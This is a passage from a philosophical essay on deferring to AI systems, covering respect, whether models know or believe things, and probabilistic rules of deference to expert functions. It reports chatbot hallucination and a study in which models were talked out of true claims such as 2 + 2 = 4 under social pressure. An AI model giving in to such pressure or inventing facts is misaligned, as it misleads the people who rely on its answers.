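On this theory, people give respect in something like an exchange for knowledge. The exchange makes sense because knowledge is hard to discover and easy to copy. *From information free riding to information sharing* (2025) models the resulting conflict mathematically. People who copy an innovation avoid the work of developing it, and the innovators may respond by hoarding what they know, which prevents anyone else from building on it. Teaching also takes effort, and Loverdo and Viciana treat the passing on of useful behaviour as a market in which the teachers' side of the exchange needs explaining. In *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance* (2025), a study of social networks in rural Colombia, Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues describe prestige as deference that people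 give freely, typically to those who can benefit others.

Unlike the bow-maker, an AI system doesn't need flattery to share what it has found, and sharing doesn't take time it could put to better use, though its owner may charge a subscription. If the theory is right, people should be able to keep learning from such a system without showing it any respect.

Learners can still use other people's respect to decide whom to copy, even if they don't feel that respect themselves. Newcomers who don't yet know who is skilled can look at whom everybody else defers to. Researchers call the tendency to copy such people prestige bias. *Rethinking prestige bias* (Chellappoo, 2020) explains that researchers typically describe the people copied as having high status, earned through skill or success, and being treated with respect and deference.

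An evolutionary explanation can't settle on its own whether deferring requires respect. A parent's love for a child presumably evolved because it kept children alive, but nobody would call that love an exchange. Respect could likewise have begun as something given in exchange for the chance to learn, and then become inseparable from trusting people. Henrich and Gil-White also use "deference" for the ingratiating behaviour, which is closer to Goffman's sense than to believing what someone says. Their theory makes it plausible that learning and respect are separable. To test whether they are, it helps to consider someone who has one without the other.

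### Deferring to someone you despise

Suppose a hospital doctor can't explain a patient's burning foot pain and sudden hair loss. The best toxicologist she can reach is serving a life sentence for poisoning his wife. She calls the prison and describes the symptoms, and he tells her it is thallium poisoning. She despises him and hangs up without thanking him, but she believes him and orders the antidote before the laboratory confirms the diagnosis.

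The doctor has surely deferred. She couldn't have made the diagnosis herself, and she believes it because he said it. She has no appraisal respect for his character, and she didn't treat him politely. She does need to think that he is telling the truth, but that may not require any respect for his honesty. Perhaps she is relying on a vice instead, and trusts him only because he is vain and couldn't bear to be wrong about a poison.

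She still has to believe that he is good at toxicology. A defender of Cappelen and Dever could say that this belief *is* respect. People say things like "I have no respect for him as a man, but I respect him as a toxicologist", and Hudson's evaluative respect seems to cover this.

In *Rethinking Respect*, Lingle gives reasons to doubt that recognising someone's excellence is enough for respect. She says she recognises that Carolina Herrera is an excellent fashion designer but can't sincerely claim to respect her as one. She also imagines a man called Stony, who admires the virtues of a woman called Saint and claims to respect her for them. Stony trusts that Saint's judgements of him are generally correct, but he treats them like feedback from a maths tutor. He feels no pleasure when she approves and no shame when she doesn't. Lingle concludes that Stony doesn't really respect Saint, because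 people who respect someone's character want that person's good opinion.

Lingle uses Stony to criticise Darwall's account of appraisal respect, but Stony is also a useful example of deference. If Saint tells Stony that he has been selfish, he will probably take her word for it. If Lingle is right about Stony, then Stony can defer to Saint about his own character without respecting her.

The doubt about AI faces a problem whether or not Lingle is right. If recognising competence is not enough for respect, the doctor and Stony show that people can defer without respect. If it is enough, people can respect an AI in the same way, since an AI can also be good at diagnosing poisons.

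The doctor's belief doesn't seem to depend on giving the prisoner credit for his years of study. Such credit may be part of respecting him as a toxicologist, and nobody gives a program credit for its accuracy. If the doctor later learned that the voice on the telephone belonged to a diagnostic program with exactly the same record as the toxicologist, she might wonder whether programs make mistakes that toxicologists don't. But if they don't, her reason for ordering the antidote was just as good.

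Contempt does make deferring harder. People often turn down good advice because they can't stand the person giving it, and a less determined doctor might never have telephoned the prison. But this shows only that respect helps people defer, just as liking a teacher helps people learn, and not that respect is part of deferring.

### Whether an AI is a sensible object of respect

Cappelen and Dever's other premise is that an AI may not be a sensible object of respect. This is clearly false of obstacle respect. It is much more plausible if they mean moral respect for persons, but then its truth depends on what makes someone a person in the relevant sense, which philosophers disagree about.

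The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several answers. Some philosophers include all human beings, and others only those humans who can themselves respect persons. Both answers exclude machines by definition. Other philosophers include anything capable of rational activity, of sympathy or of valuing things, or anything that can function as a moral agent or take part in certain social relationships. These answers might include androids and sophisticated robots, along with apes, dolphins and angels.

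Philosophers often tie respect to agency. Kant's commentators generally base human dignity on the capacities to set ends and to be autonomous. Humphries (2021), in *The Social-Relational View of Recognition Respect*, also connects recognition respect to agency, and argues that some ways of treating agents are inconsistent with respecting them as agents. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's "conversive" theory, command of language gives people a special way of influencing one another, because they can offer reasons. For Pettit, respecting someone means being firmly committed to treating them as a partner in conversation, instead of producing beliefs in them by any means that works. He takes this command of language to be unique to humans, which is harder to assume now that there are chatbots.

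Another possible ground is sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. It matters most to people who think that animals deserve moral consideration, but many of them would not infer from a mouse's ability to suffer that it is an expert whose judgment deserves weight. Sentience therefore seems even less relevant to deferring than agency does.

The data-mining system with the red light does badly by all these standards. It holds no conversations, sets no ends of its own and shows no sign of feeling anything. Chatbots and the agents built from them are harder to classify, and philosophers disagree about them. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI agents plausibly have beliefs, desires and even wellbeing, and might have them without being conscious. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), Jonathan Birch warns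 that a chatbot's humanlike behaviour is poor evidence of consciousness, because training on human text would produce such behaviour anyway. He also takes seriously the possibility that AI systems have a very unfamiliar kind of consciousness that nobody yet knows how to detect.

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that cooperative speakers care about getting things right for the people they are talking to, and that this care is a kind of respect. Anyone who shows such respect within a cooperative enterprise, he argues, deserves respect in return. He maintains that people don't owe large language models the kind of respect that belongs to cooperative speech.

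If he is right, a conversation with a chatbot falls short of an ideal conversation between people, but deferring doesn't require an ideal conversation. A historian may believe what a long-dead astronomer wrote in a private logbook about the date of an eclipse. The astronomer never thought about the historian, and so never showed her any respect that she could return.

Almotahari's conclusion is also about what people owe, whereas Cappelen and Dever's premise is about what it is sensible to respect. Nobody owes the sea anything, but it is sensible for a sailor to respect it. Likewise, it could be sensible to take an AI seriously about what is shortening people's lives even if it has no moral claim on anyone.

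### Admiring a proof

The remaining candidate is the respect people seem to have for an AI's achievements. Suppose a mathematician has been trying to prove a theorem for ten years, then reads an AI's proof of it and finds it brilliant. She might say she has a lot of respect for the system, or only that she admires the proof.

On Darwall's account, the mathematician's response to the AI's proof is probably admiration rather than appraisal respect, which concerns a person's moral character or other qualities that bear on it. If a human had found the proof, she might respect the patience and honesty that went into it, but it is doubtful whether an AI has a character to appraise.

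Lingle finds Darwall's distinction between admiration and respect arbitrary. On his account, people have the same attitude when they "admire" a sunset as when they "respect" a person, and the right word depends only on the object. She thinks respect is a different attitude. In the sense she treats as basic, to respect someone is to be inclined to see some range of questions as they do, because you value their perspective. In her example, a philosopher called Evan respects the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. Evan works hard to understand what Anderson thinks, wants to know her reasons even when he disagrees, and finds her ideas coming back to him when he writes his own papers. Nobody can respect a sunset in this way, because a sunset has no perspective.

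This makes the mathematician's case less clear. If she only wants the theorem, she is like the employee in another of Lingle's examples, who tries to see things from her boss's perspective to get a promotion. Lingle doesn't count that as respect. But the mathematician might become interested in the system's approach for its own sake, and try to see new problems in the same way. Chess players have done something similar with AlphaZero, a program whose games have influenced how people play. Whether their attitude is respect or only resembles it depends on whether the program has a perspective.

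On one reading of Cappelen and Dever's original sentence, respecting the target just *is* thinking that it knows more. But if respect is understood in Lingle's sense, the two would have to be separate requirements. Lingle describes a teacher who suddenly sees a maths problem the way a mistaken pupil has been seeing it. If she does this because she values the pupil's perspective, she respects the pupil in Lingle's sense, but she doesn't think that the pupil knows more maths than she does.

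Respect in Lingle's sense can even make deference unnecessary, because it aims at understanding. Someone who understands another person's perspective can apply it to new cases without that person's help. Speakers who defer to the AI about "gloobish" can't do this, so they have to check the red light for every new patient.

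## Whether AI systems know more than we do

If an AI knows nothing, then anyone who thinks that it knows more than they do is mistaken. Philosophers have never agreed on a definition of knowledge, but most accept that someone who knows a thing meets three conditions. The thing is true, the person believes it, and the belief has something more in its favour than being true. On one view, this extra ingredient is justification, meaning good reasons or evidence. Reliabilists think it is enough that the belief came from a process that usually produces true beliefs. (Most philosophers also want to exclude luck. Someone who reads the right time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier has a justified true belief about the time, but doesn't know it.)

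### Truth and reliability

Current models seem able to meet the conditions of truth and reliability, at least on some subjects. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists in areas of theoretical physics ranging from fluid flow to cosmology. Without AI, a world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring specialities would need considerably longer. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could search the web and write and run programs. It got 49 of the 50 final answers right, for an average of less than $3 each.

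One problem asked for the Page time, which physicists use to study how information leaves black holes, for a particular four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper had solved a similar problem in five dimensions. The solver had to find that paper, adapt its equations to four dimensions, and solve them numerically, taking care near the points where they break down. This took one of the paper's authors about a day. Two weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them and got the wrong answer.

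Luck can't explain Astra's score, because the answers were too hard to guess. Astra probably hadn't memorised them either. As far as Chandra and colleagues know, none of the answers was publicly available, though a leak is possible because some of the experts had used AI tools on their problems. Astra had evidently memorised a lot of physics, since it still solved 46 problems without web search, but remembering a formula is compatible with knowing it.

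The test was small, and each system took it only once. A score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a long-run success rate as low as about 89 percent, which would still be impressive. The one problem Astra failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other system solved it either.

A pocket calculator gives right answers more reliably than Astra, but hardly anyone would say that it knows the square root of 1,369. The usual explanation is that a calculator doesn't believe anything. So for a reliabilist, whether Astra knows the answers to the physics problems depends mostly on whether it believes them.

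### From answering to believing

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever start from what anyone can observe in a conversation with ChatGPT, rather than first showing that it has beliefs and then asking whether these amount to knowledge. The part of their argument about knowledge runs as follows.

1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them, often correctly.
2. If something reliably gives correct answers to various questions about a subject, it knows things about that subject.
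3. If something knows a thing, it also believes it.
4. So ChatGPT knows and believes things.

They defend the first premise by arguing that people are extremely good at telling which things have minds. If pressed for a number, they would say people are right well over 99 percent of the time. People don't think refrigerators have minds, and even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, didn't fool anyone for long. A vice-president who typed messages to it without knowing it was a program objected that "this is ridiculous" after four of its sentences. People have talked with modern chatbots for much longer than that, and many still judge that the chatbots are answering them.

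But people acquired this excellent record in a world where almost everything that could hold a conversation was human. Cappelen and Dever raise a version of this worry in a note. People may be detecting something that usually accompanies minds, such as being a person, rather than minds themselves. Their record would then tell us little about a talking machine. This seems to me the weakest point in the argument, because chatbots are exactly the case in which one is present without the other.

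Someone might accept that models answer questions but resist the second premise. Cappelen and Dever imagine a man called Adam, who agrees that Claude has told him the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows what it is. They reply that people constantly infer knowledge from correct answers, and that exams would be pointless otherwise. If Adam makes this inference about students but not about Claude, he needs to give a reason for treating them differently. They add that if Claude doesn't know the answers, its continued success looks like a fluke.

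But success without knowledge need not be a fluke. A calculator's success isn't a fluke, and its circuits explain it without any mention of knowledge. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a calculator only displays numbers and doesn't answer questions, but then their argument again depends mostly on its first premise.

They also insist that their premises describe good evidence for knowledge and belief, rather than define either. If Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife, we can reasonably conclude that Jones is the murderer, even though an innocent person could be in the same position. Similarly, they say, a critic has to identify something that minds need and show that ChatGPT lacks it, rather than just imagine a mindless machine that talks like a person.

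The third premise, that knowledge requires belief, is the least controversial, though some philosophers reject it. They point to the nervous examinee who gives all the right dates while convinced that he is guessing. If he knows the dates without believing them, a model might know things without believing them too. Most philosophers accept the premise, but anyone who accepts it and is sure that ChatGPT has no beliefs can reverse the argument and conclude that ChatGPT has no knowledge, and so was never really answering questions.

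The argument reverses Cappelen and Dever's view in their paper on alien content, where they expected familiar AI systems to have "states only analogically like beliefs". A reader persuaded by the main argument of *Going Whole Hog* should therefore reject the old worry about knowledge that its eighth chapter repeats, at least when people defer to a chatbot. The data-mining system in the lifespan case is different because a red light can't answer a variety of questions. The argument would apply more naturally if researchers gave the same data to a model like Astra and could question it about what it had found.

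### Hallucination and justification

An obvious objection is that chatbots make things up. Cappelen and Dever adapted an example of Douglas Hofstadter's and asked ChatGPT for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot. It replied that Dave Yeates had walked from Dover to Calais in 1975, at low tide, in about five hours and two minutes. They then asked whether anyone could cross the Channel on foot, and it explained why this was impossible.

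Cappelen and Dever reply first that people are just as capable of talking nonsense. Eight-year-olds contradict themselves, invent stories and answer questions that nobody asked, and no one concludes that they lack beliefs. A critic could say that models make too many mistakes, or mistakes that are too wild, or mistakes on tasks that are too easy. To the charge of too many mistakes, Cappelen and Dever respond that scores depend heavily on the tasks chosen and go out of date. One early model solved only 1 percent of a set of block-stacking puzzles that humans solved 78 percent of the time, but a later version had no difficulty with simple puzzles of this kind.

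Wild mistakes may have an explanation. The question about the Channel presupposed that somebody had walked across it, so a system with a strong tendency to do as asked had no good answer to give. Tasks that are easy for humans may also be hard for a model. People see the hollow back of a mask as a normal, protruding face because human vision works well only in the conditions it evolved for. A model's training may likewise have suited it to different conditions from ours.

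These replies give more support to the claim that AI systems have beliefs than to the claim that they have knowledge. The child who invents a helicopter ride certainly has a mind, but doesn't know anything about the ride. The second premise requires *reliable* answers, so a model that hallucinates about a subject doesn't know much about it, whatever else is going on inside the model. It can still know about other subjects, and one model's hallucinations don't count against another model's record. For example, an older chatbot's invention of Dave Yeates doesn't make Astra's physics calculations less reliable.

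Another objection is that a language model can't have justified beliefs because it has no senses and can't check anything against the world. Cappelen and Dever think it is too simple to reply that the model learned its facts by reading the training data, as a person might learn from an atlas that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia. During training the model doesn't yet understand English, so it can't learn facts by reading the text. It also ends up knowing things the data didn't contain and rejecting some things it did contain.

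They suggest instead that ChatGPT believes things because it is disposed to say them, and that these dispositions also serve as its evidence. They compare the dispositions to a native speaker's feel for grammar. Speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, usually without being able to state the rule, and their feeling is good evidence because long exposure to the language produced it. Similarly, training data written by people in contact with the world shaped what the model is disposed to say. They allow that these dispositions might be evidence only in some extended sense.

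But ChatGPT was also disposed to say that Dave Yeates walked to Calais. If being disposed to say something is always evidence for it, then ChatGPT has evidence for every one of its hallucinations. Cappelen and Dever could reply that these dispositions are good evidence only where training has made them accurate, just as a feel for grammar is weak evidence in a language that someone started learning last week. I think that reply is right, but it makes their account of justification very close to reliabilism.

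In any case, the objection is weaker against newer systems. Astra could look up papers, write programs and read their results. A physicist asked to justify an answer would also cite papers and program results.

### Whether models believe anything

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Goldstein and Levinstein check whether language models satisfy existing theories of the mind. They divide the question in two, since beliefs require both internal representations of the world and dispositions to act on them.

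They are confident about the first part. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Its error rate was only 1.7 percent. According to Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, later researchers altered the activity so that it represented a square differently, and the model's next move changed to suit the altered board. So the model apparently used the information it carried about the board to choose its moves.

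Goldstein and Levinstein leave the second part open. On a common view, to believe that it is raining is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it were raining, such as taking an umbrella if you want to stay dry. A model might represent the world very accurately without acting on that representation in any consistent way. If its answers change whenever somebody rewords the question, it is hard to say which answer expresses its belief. Goldstein and Levinstein think that the behaviour of models in games suggests real plans, but they do not consider this evidence decisive.

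Goldstein and Levinstein also consider an argument based on the philosopher Grace Helton's view that having a belief requires being able to revise it in response to strong evidence. A chatbot's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while people use it, so perhaps it can't revise anything and therefore has no beliefs. They reply that models do learn from the text in a conversation, even if they don't retain it afterwards.

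*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that language models are trained from start to finish to predict tokens (words or pieces of words), so any implicit beliefs they have are about statistical correlations between tokens. If this is right, Astra may have beliefs about which symbols tend to follow "Page time", but it has none about black holes.

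Millière and Buckner think that such arguments confuse the task that shaped a system with everything the system does. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict moves, but it developed an internal map of the board because the map helped it predict them. Chatbots also undergo further training, which rewards helpful and accurate answers. This is a good reply to the claim that a predictor can have beliefs only about symbols. But it doesn't show that Astra has beliefs about black holes. The rules of Othello are far simpler than the world, and it is more controversial whether large models have similar maps of the world.

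The sceptic can also point out that nobody has found a belief inside a model. Millière and Buckner describe probes trained to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements, probably because they had learned to detect some superficial feature that true sentences often share. But the model may still represent truth in a way the probes missed. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines two general strategies for debunking claims that language models have minds. It concludes that neither is decisive and that both tend to assume what they are supposed to prove.

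*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) offers more recent evidence on the question that Goldstein and Levinstein left open. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three settings and asked them to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of hidden roles was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. They used 16 prompts for each case. In some they asked how likely something was, and in others they asked for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet at certain odds.

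Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. They interpret *z* as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

logit(probability of yes) = α + β × logit(*z*),

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and α and β are constants estimated separately for each prompt. The formula is deliberately restrictive. For example, it doesn't allow a model to be keenest on testing the patients it is half sure about, and less keen on those it thinks are certainly ill. If a model's decisions depended mainly on the wording of the prompt, one number per case would predict them badly.

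They estimated *z* from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly between 80 and 95 percent of the time and explained roughly 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the responses. Weaker models' responses were much less predictable. Using two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

Interpretationists think that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts its behavior well. For them, this is strong evidence that the best models have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder don't take a position on whether interpretationism is true. The evidence is weaker for someone who thinks that belief requires a particular kind of internal state, or consciousness. All of the "actions" were also responses to prompts about a single uncertain fact, so the experiment provides little evidence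 about whether models pursue long plans based on their beliefs.

There is also evidence that a model's commitments can be easy to dislodge. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 out of some very secure claims. They used social pressure and general scepticism, without giving any evidence against the claims. After a researcher proposed that they were friends and that friends should trust each other, some models agreed that Barcelona was the capital of Spain. Others stopped defending 2 + 2 = 4. Some of the newer models held out for longer, but they could still be swayed.

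Sokol and colleagues conclude that these claims are not core beliefs for the models, and they leave open whether the models have beliefs at all. A person who let a new friend talk them out of elementary arithmetic would be very gullible, but they would presumably have believed it before the conversation. So the results may show only that a model's knowledge can be short-lived. That still matters to someone relying on a chatbot, because arguing with it too much before asking for the answer may make the answer less reliable.

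### If knowledge is too much to ask

Cappelen and Dever offer two fallback positions in the alien-content paper for readers who still doubt that an AI can know things. They do so because the purpose of content may involve knowledge. For instance, a chain of uses may determine whom "Aristotle" refers to because people use names to pass on information and build knowledge about distant things.

The first fallback is to say that the people who use the output have the knowledge. On this view, a program that classifies tumours as malignant or benign need not know anything, as long as doctors gain knowledge from its results. This may explain why the program's output has content, but it doesn't help explain deference. If only the doctors have knowledge, they would be wrong to think that the program knows more than they do.

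The second fallback treats human knowledge as one form of a broader state, tracking evidence. David Chalmers has made a similar proposal about beliefs and desires. According to Millière and Buckner, he wants researchers to look inside models for "generalized propositional attitudes", which leave out features specific to human minds.

This position is more promising for deference, because people could think that an AI tracks the evidence on a subject better than they do without deciding whether it knows anything in the ordinary sense. But Cappelen and Dever don't explain which states would qualify, and a thermometer might, since it tracks the temperature. They would probably require a state that responds to many kinds of evidence. That would exclude the thermometer but might include the data-mining system, which combines hospital records, weather patterns and traffic data.

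This is relevant to the original worry, though a critic could complain that it changes the subject from knowledge to something easier. The worry was only that AI systems may lack "knowledge as we understand it", which leaves room for a state that differs from human knowledge but is just as useful to someone who needs an answer.

### Knowing more

Suppose two physicists accept Astra's score but disagree about whether it has beliefs. They can't set that disagreement aside and agree that Astra knows more than they do about some calculation, because if Astra knows nothing, it doesn't know more than anybody, however many problems it solves. In this respect "knows more" is unlike "taller", since people can agree that one child is taller than another without agreeing about how tall a child must be to count as tall.

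So whether the claim is true depends on what knowledge requires. If knowledge requires only reliably true answers, the claim is true of the physics problems. If it also requires beliefs in the interpretationist's sense, the claim is probably true, given Smolin and Wilder's results for other capable models. If it requires consciousness, the claim may well be false. All of these views are compatible with Astra being right more often than the physicists, and not by luck.

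The answer also depends on whether "we" means individuals or humanity as a whole. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems, so Astra easily outdoes each individual. But an expert had supplied an answer to each problem beforehand, so humanity as a whole seemed to know all the answers.

Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of Astra's correct answers wrong. When they looked again with the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Once the experts had corrected these, it was clear that Astra had solved each of those problems correctly when the person who set it had not. If Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, probably nobody would have noticed.

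The experts could find their own mistakes, so they didn't simply take Astra's word for it. People can also check an AI's solution to a problem that no human had solved. AI agents did this with the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. For a while only the AI has the proof, but mathematicians can then read it and know the result for themselves. In the lifespan case there may be nothing comparable to read, and the system's advantage over humans could last much longer.

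An AI system could also be better than people at calculations without knowing more about physics. Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, AI agents lack a physicist's taste in problems and are poor at switching to a simpler, equally interesting problem when the original is too hard. These shortcomings would matter a lot if people wanted an AI to run a physics department, but they matter less for borrowing a word like "gloobish". In that case the community has already chosen its question and mainly needs a system that can tell which things have the factor better than people can.

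## Deferring to things that know nothing

Philosophers who work on probability often say that people should defer to the chance that a coin will land heads. A chance doesn't know anything, and it would be odd to respect one. In *Deference Done Right*, Pettigrew and Titelbaum say that people might defer to their own future opinions, or to the degree to which evidence supports a claim. If this is the kind of deference that borrowing a meaning requires, then Cappelen and Dever's doubt is mistaken, and nobody has to settle what AI systems know.

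### The basic rule

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. An expert function is anything that assigns probabilities to claims and that a person treats as a guide. It could be a weather service's forecasts, a program's outputs or the objective chances. The person usually doesn't know beforehand which probabilities it will assign.

Gallow (2023), in *Local and global deference*, states the rule for deferring to such a function. Your credence in a claim A, given that the expert's probability for A is *n*, should be *n*. In symbols,

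C(A | E(A) = *n*) = *n*,

where C is your credence, E is the expert function and the vertical bar means "given that". So if you defer to the weather service about rain and learn that it gives rain a probability of 70 percent, you become 70 percent confident of rain. (Gallow also considers a version in which you adopt all of the expert's probabilities at once, and proves that the two versions differ only for one very contrived kind of expert.)

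People can follow the rule on one subject but not another. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a weather forecaster, to whom you defer about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

### Chances and future selves

David Lewis called his version the Principal Principle because it seemed to him to capture everything we know about chance. *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980) introduces it with a quiz about a coin to be tossed at noon. If you are sure that the chance of heads is 50 percent, you should be 50 percent confident of heads. Lewis says you should be just as confident if the coin has landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, provided you are still sure that the chance this time is 50 percent. The earlier tosses matter only as evidence about the chance, and you are already sure what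 the chance is.

But suppose it is now afternoon, and a fairly reliable witness tells you that the coin landed heads. You should be nearly certain of heads, even though the chance just before noon was 50 percent. Lewis calls evidence like this inadmissible, because it bears on the outcome directly instead of through the chance. The Principal Principle therefore applies only if all your evidence is admissible.

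The principle also gives advice to someone who is unsure what the chance is. In Lewis's example, you are 27 percent confident that the chance of heads is 50 percent, 22 percent confident that it is 35 percent, and 51 percent confident that it is 80 percent. Your credence in heads should be the average of the possible chances, weighted by how likely you think each one is:

(0.27 × 0.50) + (0.22 × 0.35) + (0.51 × 0.80) = 0.62.

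Someone waiting for the output of a diagnostic program that they defer to could calculate their present credence in the same way.

Bas van Fraassen's principle of Reflection (1984) applies the rule to your future self. Given that you will be 80 percent confident tomorrow that your wrist is broken, you should be 80 percent confident now. This makes sense if you are having an X-ray in the morning, since tomorrow you will have today's evidence and the X-ray too. Weatherson explains in *Deference and Infinite Frames* (2026) that the expert in such a case is just the state you will be in once you have learned something.

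Reflection is bad advice for someone whose judgement is about to get worse. If a man knows that six pints will make him certain he can drive home safely, he should not be certain of it now. His future self will have beliefs and even some new evidence, but he shouldn't defer to that self about driving. Someone predicting a coin toss should defer to the coin's chance of landing heads, even though a chance has no beliefs. So having a mind is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a good expert function.

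### More evidence or better judgement

In *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), Ned Hall distinguished two reasons for treating something as an expert. A database expert has more evidence than you do. An analyst expert is better than you at judging what evidence supports, though it may have less evidence than you.

The difference matters when you have evidence that the expert lacks. Suppose a cardiologist who has seen only a patient's test results gives a heart attack a probability of 10 percent. The patient hasn't told anyone that he took cocaine last night. He would be foolish to settle on 10 percent, however brilliant the cardiologist is. He should adopt the probability that the cardiologist would give to a heart attack in someone with those results who had taken cocaine. If F is your extra evidence, the rule for an analyst is

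C(A | F and E(A | F) = *n*) = *n*.

The easiest way for the patient to follow this rule is to tell the cardiologist about the cocaine.

An AI can be either kind of expert, depending on the task. A chess engine is purely an analyst, because the commentator can see the whole board too. A chatbot that looks up whether a train is late mainly has better evidence, so a passenger who can see the departure board doesn't need it. GPT-6 Astra was mostly an analyst on the theoretical physics problems, although it could also search for papers.

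The data-mining system in the lifespan case is an analyst compared with humanity as a whole, because people supplied all its data. Compared with any one doctor, it is both, since no doctor could read all those records. But a doctor may also know something that isn't in them, such as that a patient lied about where she had been working. The doctor would want to know how likely the patient is to have the factor given that lie, which a red light doesn't show. A system that could take the new information into account would be much more useful to the doctor, even if it were no more accurate on the original records.

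### Experts that are unsure of themselves

The basic rule fails if the expert is not certain that its own opinions are the expert ones. Dorst and colleagues call such an expert modest. Their simplest example has two possibilities, which could be two versions of a diagnostic program. A hospital has installed version A or version B, nobody remembers which, and you think they are equally likely. The program can estimate which version it is. Version A assigns 90 percent probability to being version A, and version B assigns 80 percent to being version B.

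Now suppose the program gives a 90 percent probability to being version A. Only version A would do that, so you should be certain that it is version A. But the basic rule tells you to be only 90 percent confident, so you can't follow it, even though the program is clearly a better guide than your own guess.

One repair treats the program as an analyst that lacks one piece of evidence, its own probabilities. Under this rule, which philosophers call New Reflection, you should adopt the probabilities the program would have if it took that evidence into account. Version A would then be certain that it was version A, as you are, and the conflict would disappear.

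Dorst and colleagues object that New Reflection is too weak. Suppose a program has two versions, A and B, and each gives a probability of 80 percent to being the other. You can still satisfy New Reflection, because either version could work out which one it was from its own probabilities. But if you let the program bet on which version it was, it would lose every time, so nobody who understood this would defer to it.

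They propose a condition of intermediate strength, called total trust. For any quantity X and any number *t*, your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least *t*, should also be at least *t*. This covers probabilities, because if X is 1 when a claim is true and 0 when it is false, your estimate of X is your credence in the claim. The original program meets this condition. Given that it assigns a probability of at least 90 percent to being version A, your probability that it is version A is 100 percent. The program that always bets wrongly doesn't meet the condition, because given that it assigns a probability of at least 80 percent to being version A, your probability that it is version A is zero.

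Dorst and colleagues prove that total trust is equivalent to each of two more familiar attitudes, so it is less arbitrary than it may look. The first is that you would rather let the expert make any decision for you, using its probabilities and your aims, than decide with your present credences. The second is that you expect its estimates to be more accurate than yours by every reasonable measure of accuracy. Levinstein proves a similar result about single questions in *Accuracy, Deference, and Chance*.

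The proof about decisions assumes finitely many possibilities. Weatherson constructs an infinite case in which a person totally trusts an adviser whose chosen bet may pay nothing every time, even though any bet on the list would have paid something on average. The case requires prizes that grow without limit, so it matters little for decisions in a hospital.

On a single question, you can also totally trust an expert that has a known bias. Suppose a program assesses paintings, half of which are forgeries. It assigns a quarter of the paintings a 100 percent probability of being forged and another quarter zero, and it is always right about both groups. It assigns the rest 60 percent, but only half of them are forgeries. (The numbers, though not the paintings, come from an example by Dorst and colleagues.) A dealer who knows all this can't follow the basic rule, because she should be 50 percent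 confident that a painting is forged when the program assigns 60.

But she can totally trust it about forgery. Two thirds of the paintings to which it gives at least 60 percent are forgeries, as are one third of those to which it gives at most 60 percent. So she would do better to buy according to the program's estimates than to assume that every painting has a 50 percent chance of being forged. She would do better still if she treated its estimates of 60 percent as 50 percent. AI systems are often a little overconfident or underconfident, and a definition of deference that excluded them all for this would be much too strict.

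Total trust also helps the researcher who is convinced that the data-mining system knows nothing. She can consistently expect it to be more accurate than she is, even though she can't think that it knows more.

### Disagreeing with an AI

Suppose you and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has a certain disease. Yes and no are equally likely beforehand. Whichever answer is correct, the AI gets it right 90 percent of the time and you get it right 70 percent of the time. Your errors and the AI's are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong when you are wrong. The four possible results have these probabilities:

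| | You are right | You are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI is right** | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| **The AI is wrong** | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 |

You disagree when exactly one of you is right, which has a probability of 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34. If you disagree, the AI is right with probability 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. You agree when you are both right or both wrong, which has a probability of 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66. If you agree, your shared answer is right with probability 0.63/0.66, or about 0.95.

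So you should side with the AI when you disagree, but with less than 90 percent confidence. Ninety percent would be correct if you had no opinion of your own, but your opinion is a small piece of evidence that the AI lacks. In this example it never changes which answer you should accept, but it may change what you should do. A surgeon who operates only when she is at least 85 percent sure should operate if she agrees with the AI and order another test if she doesn't.

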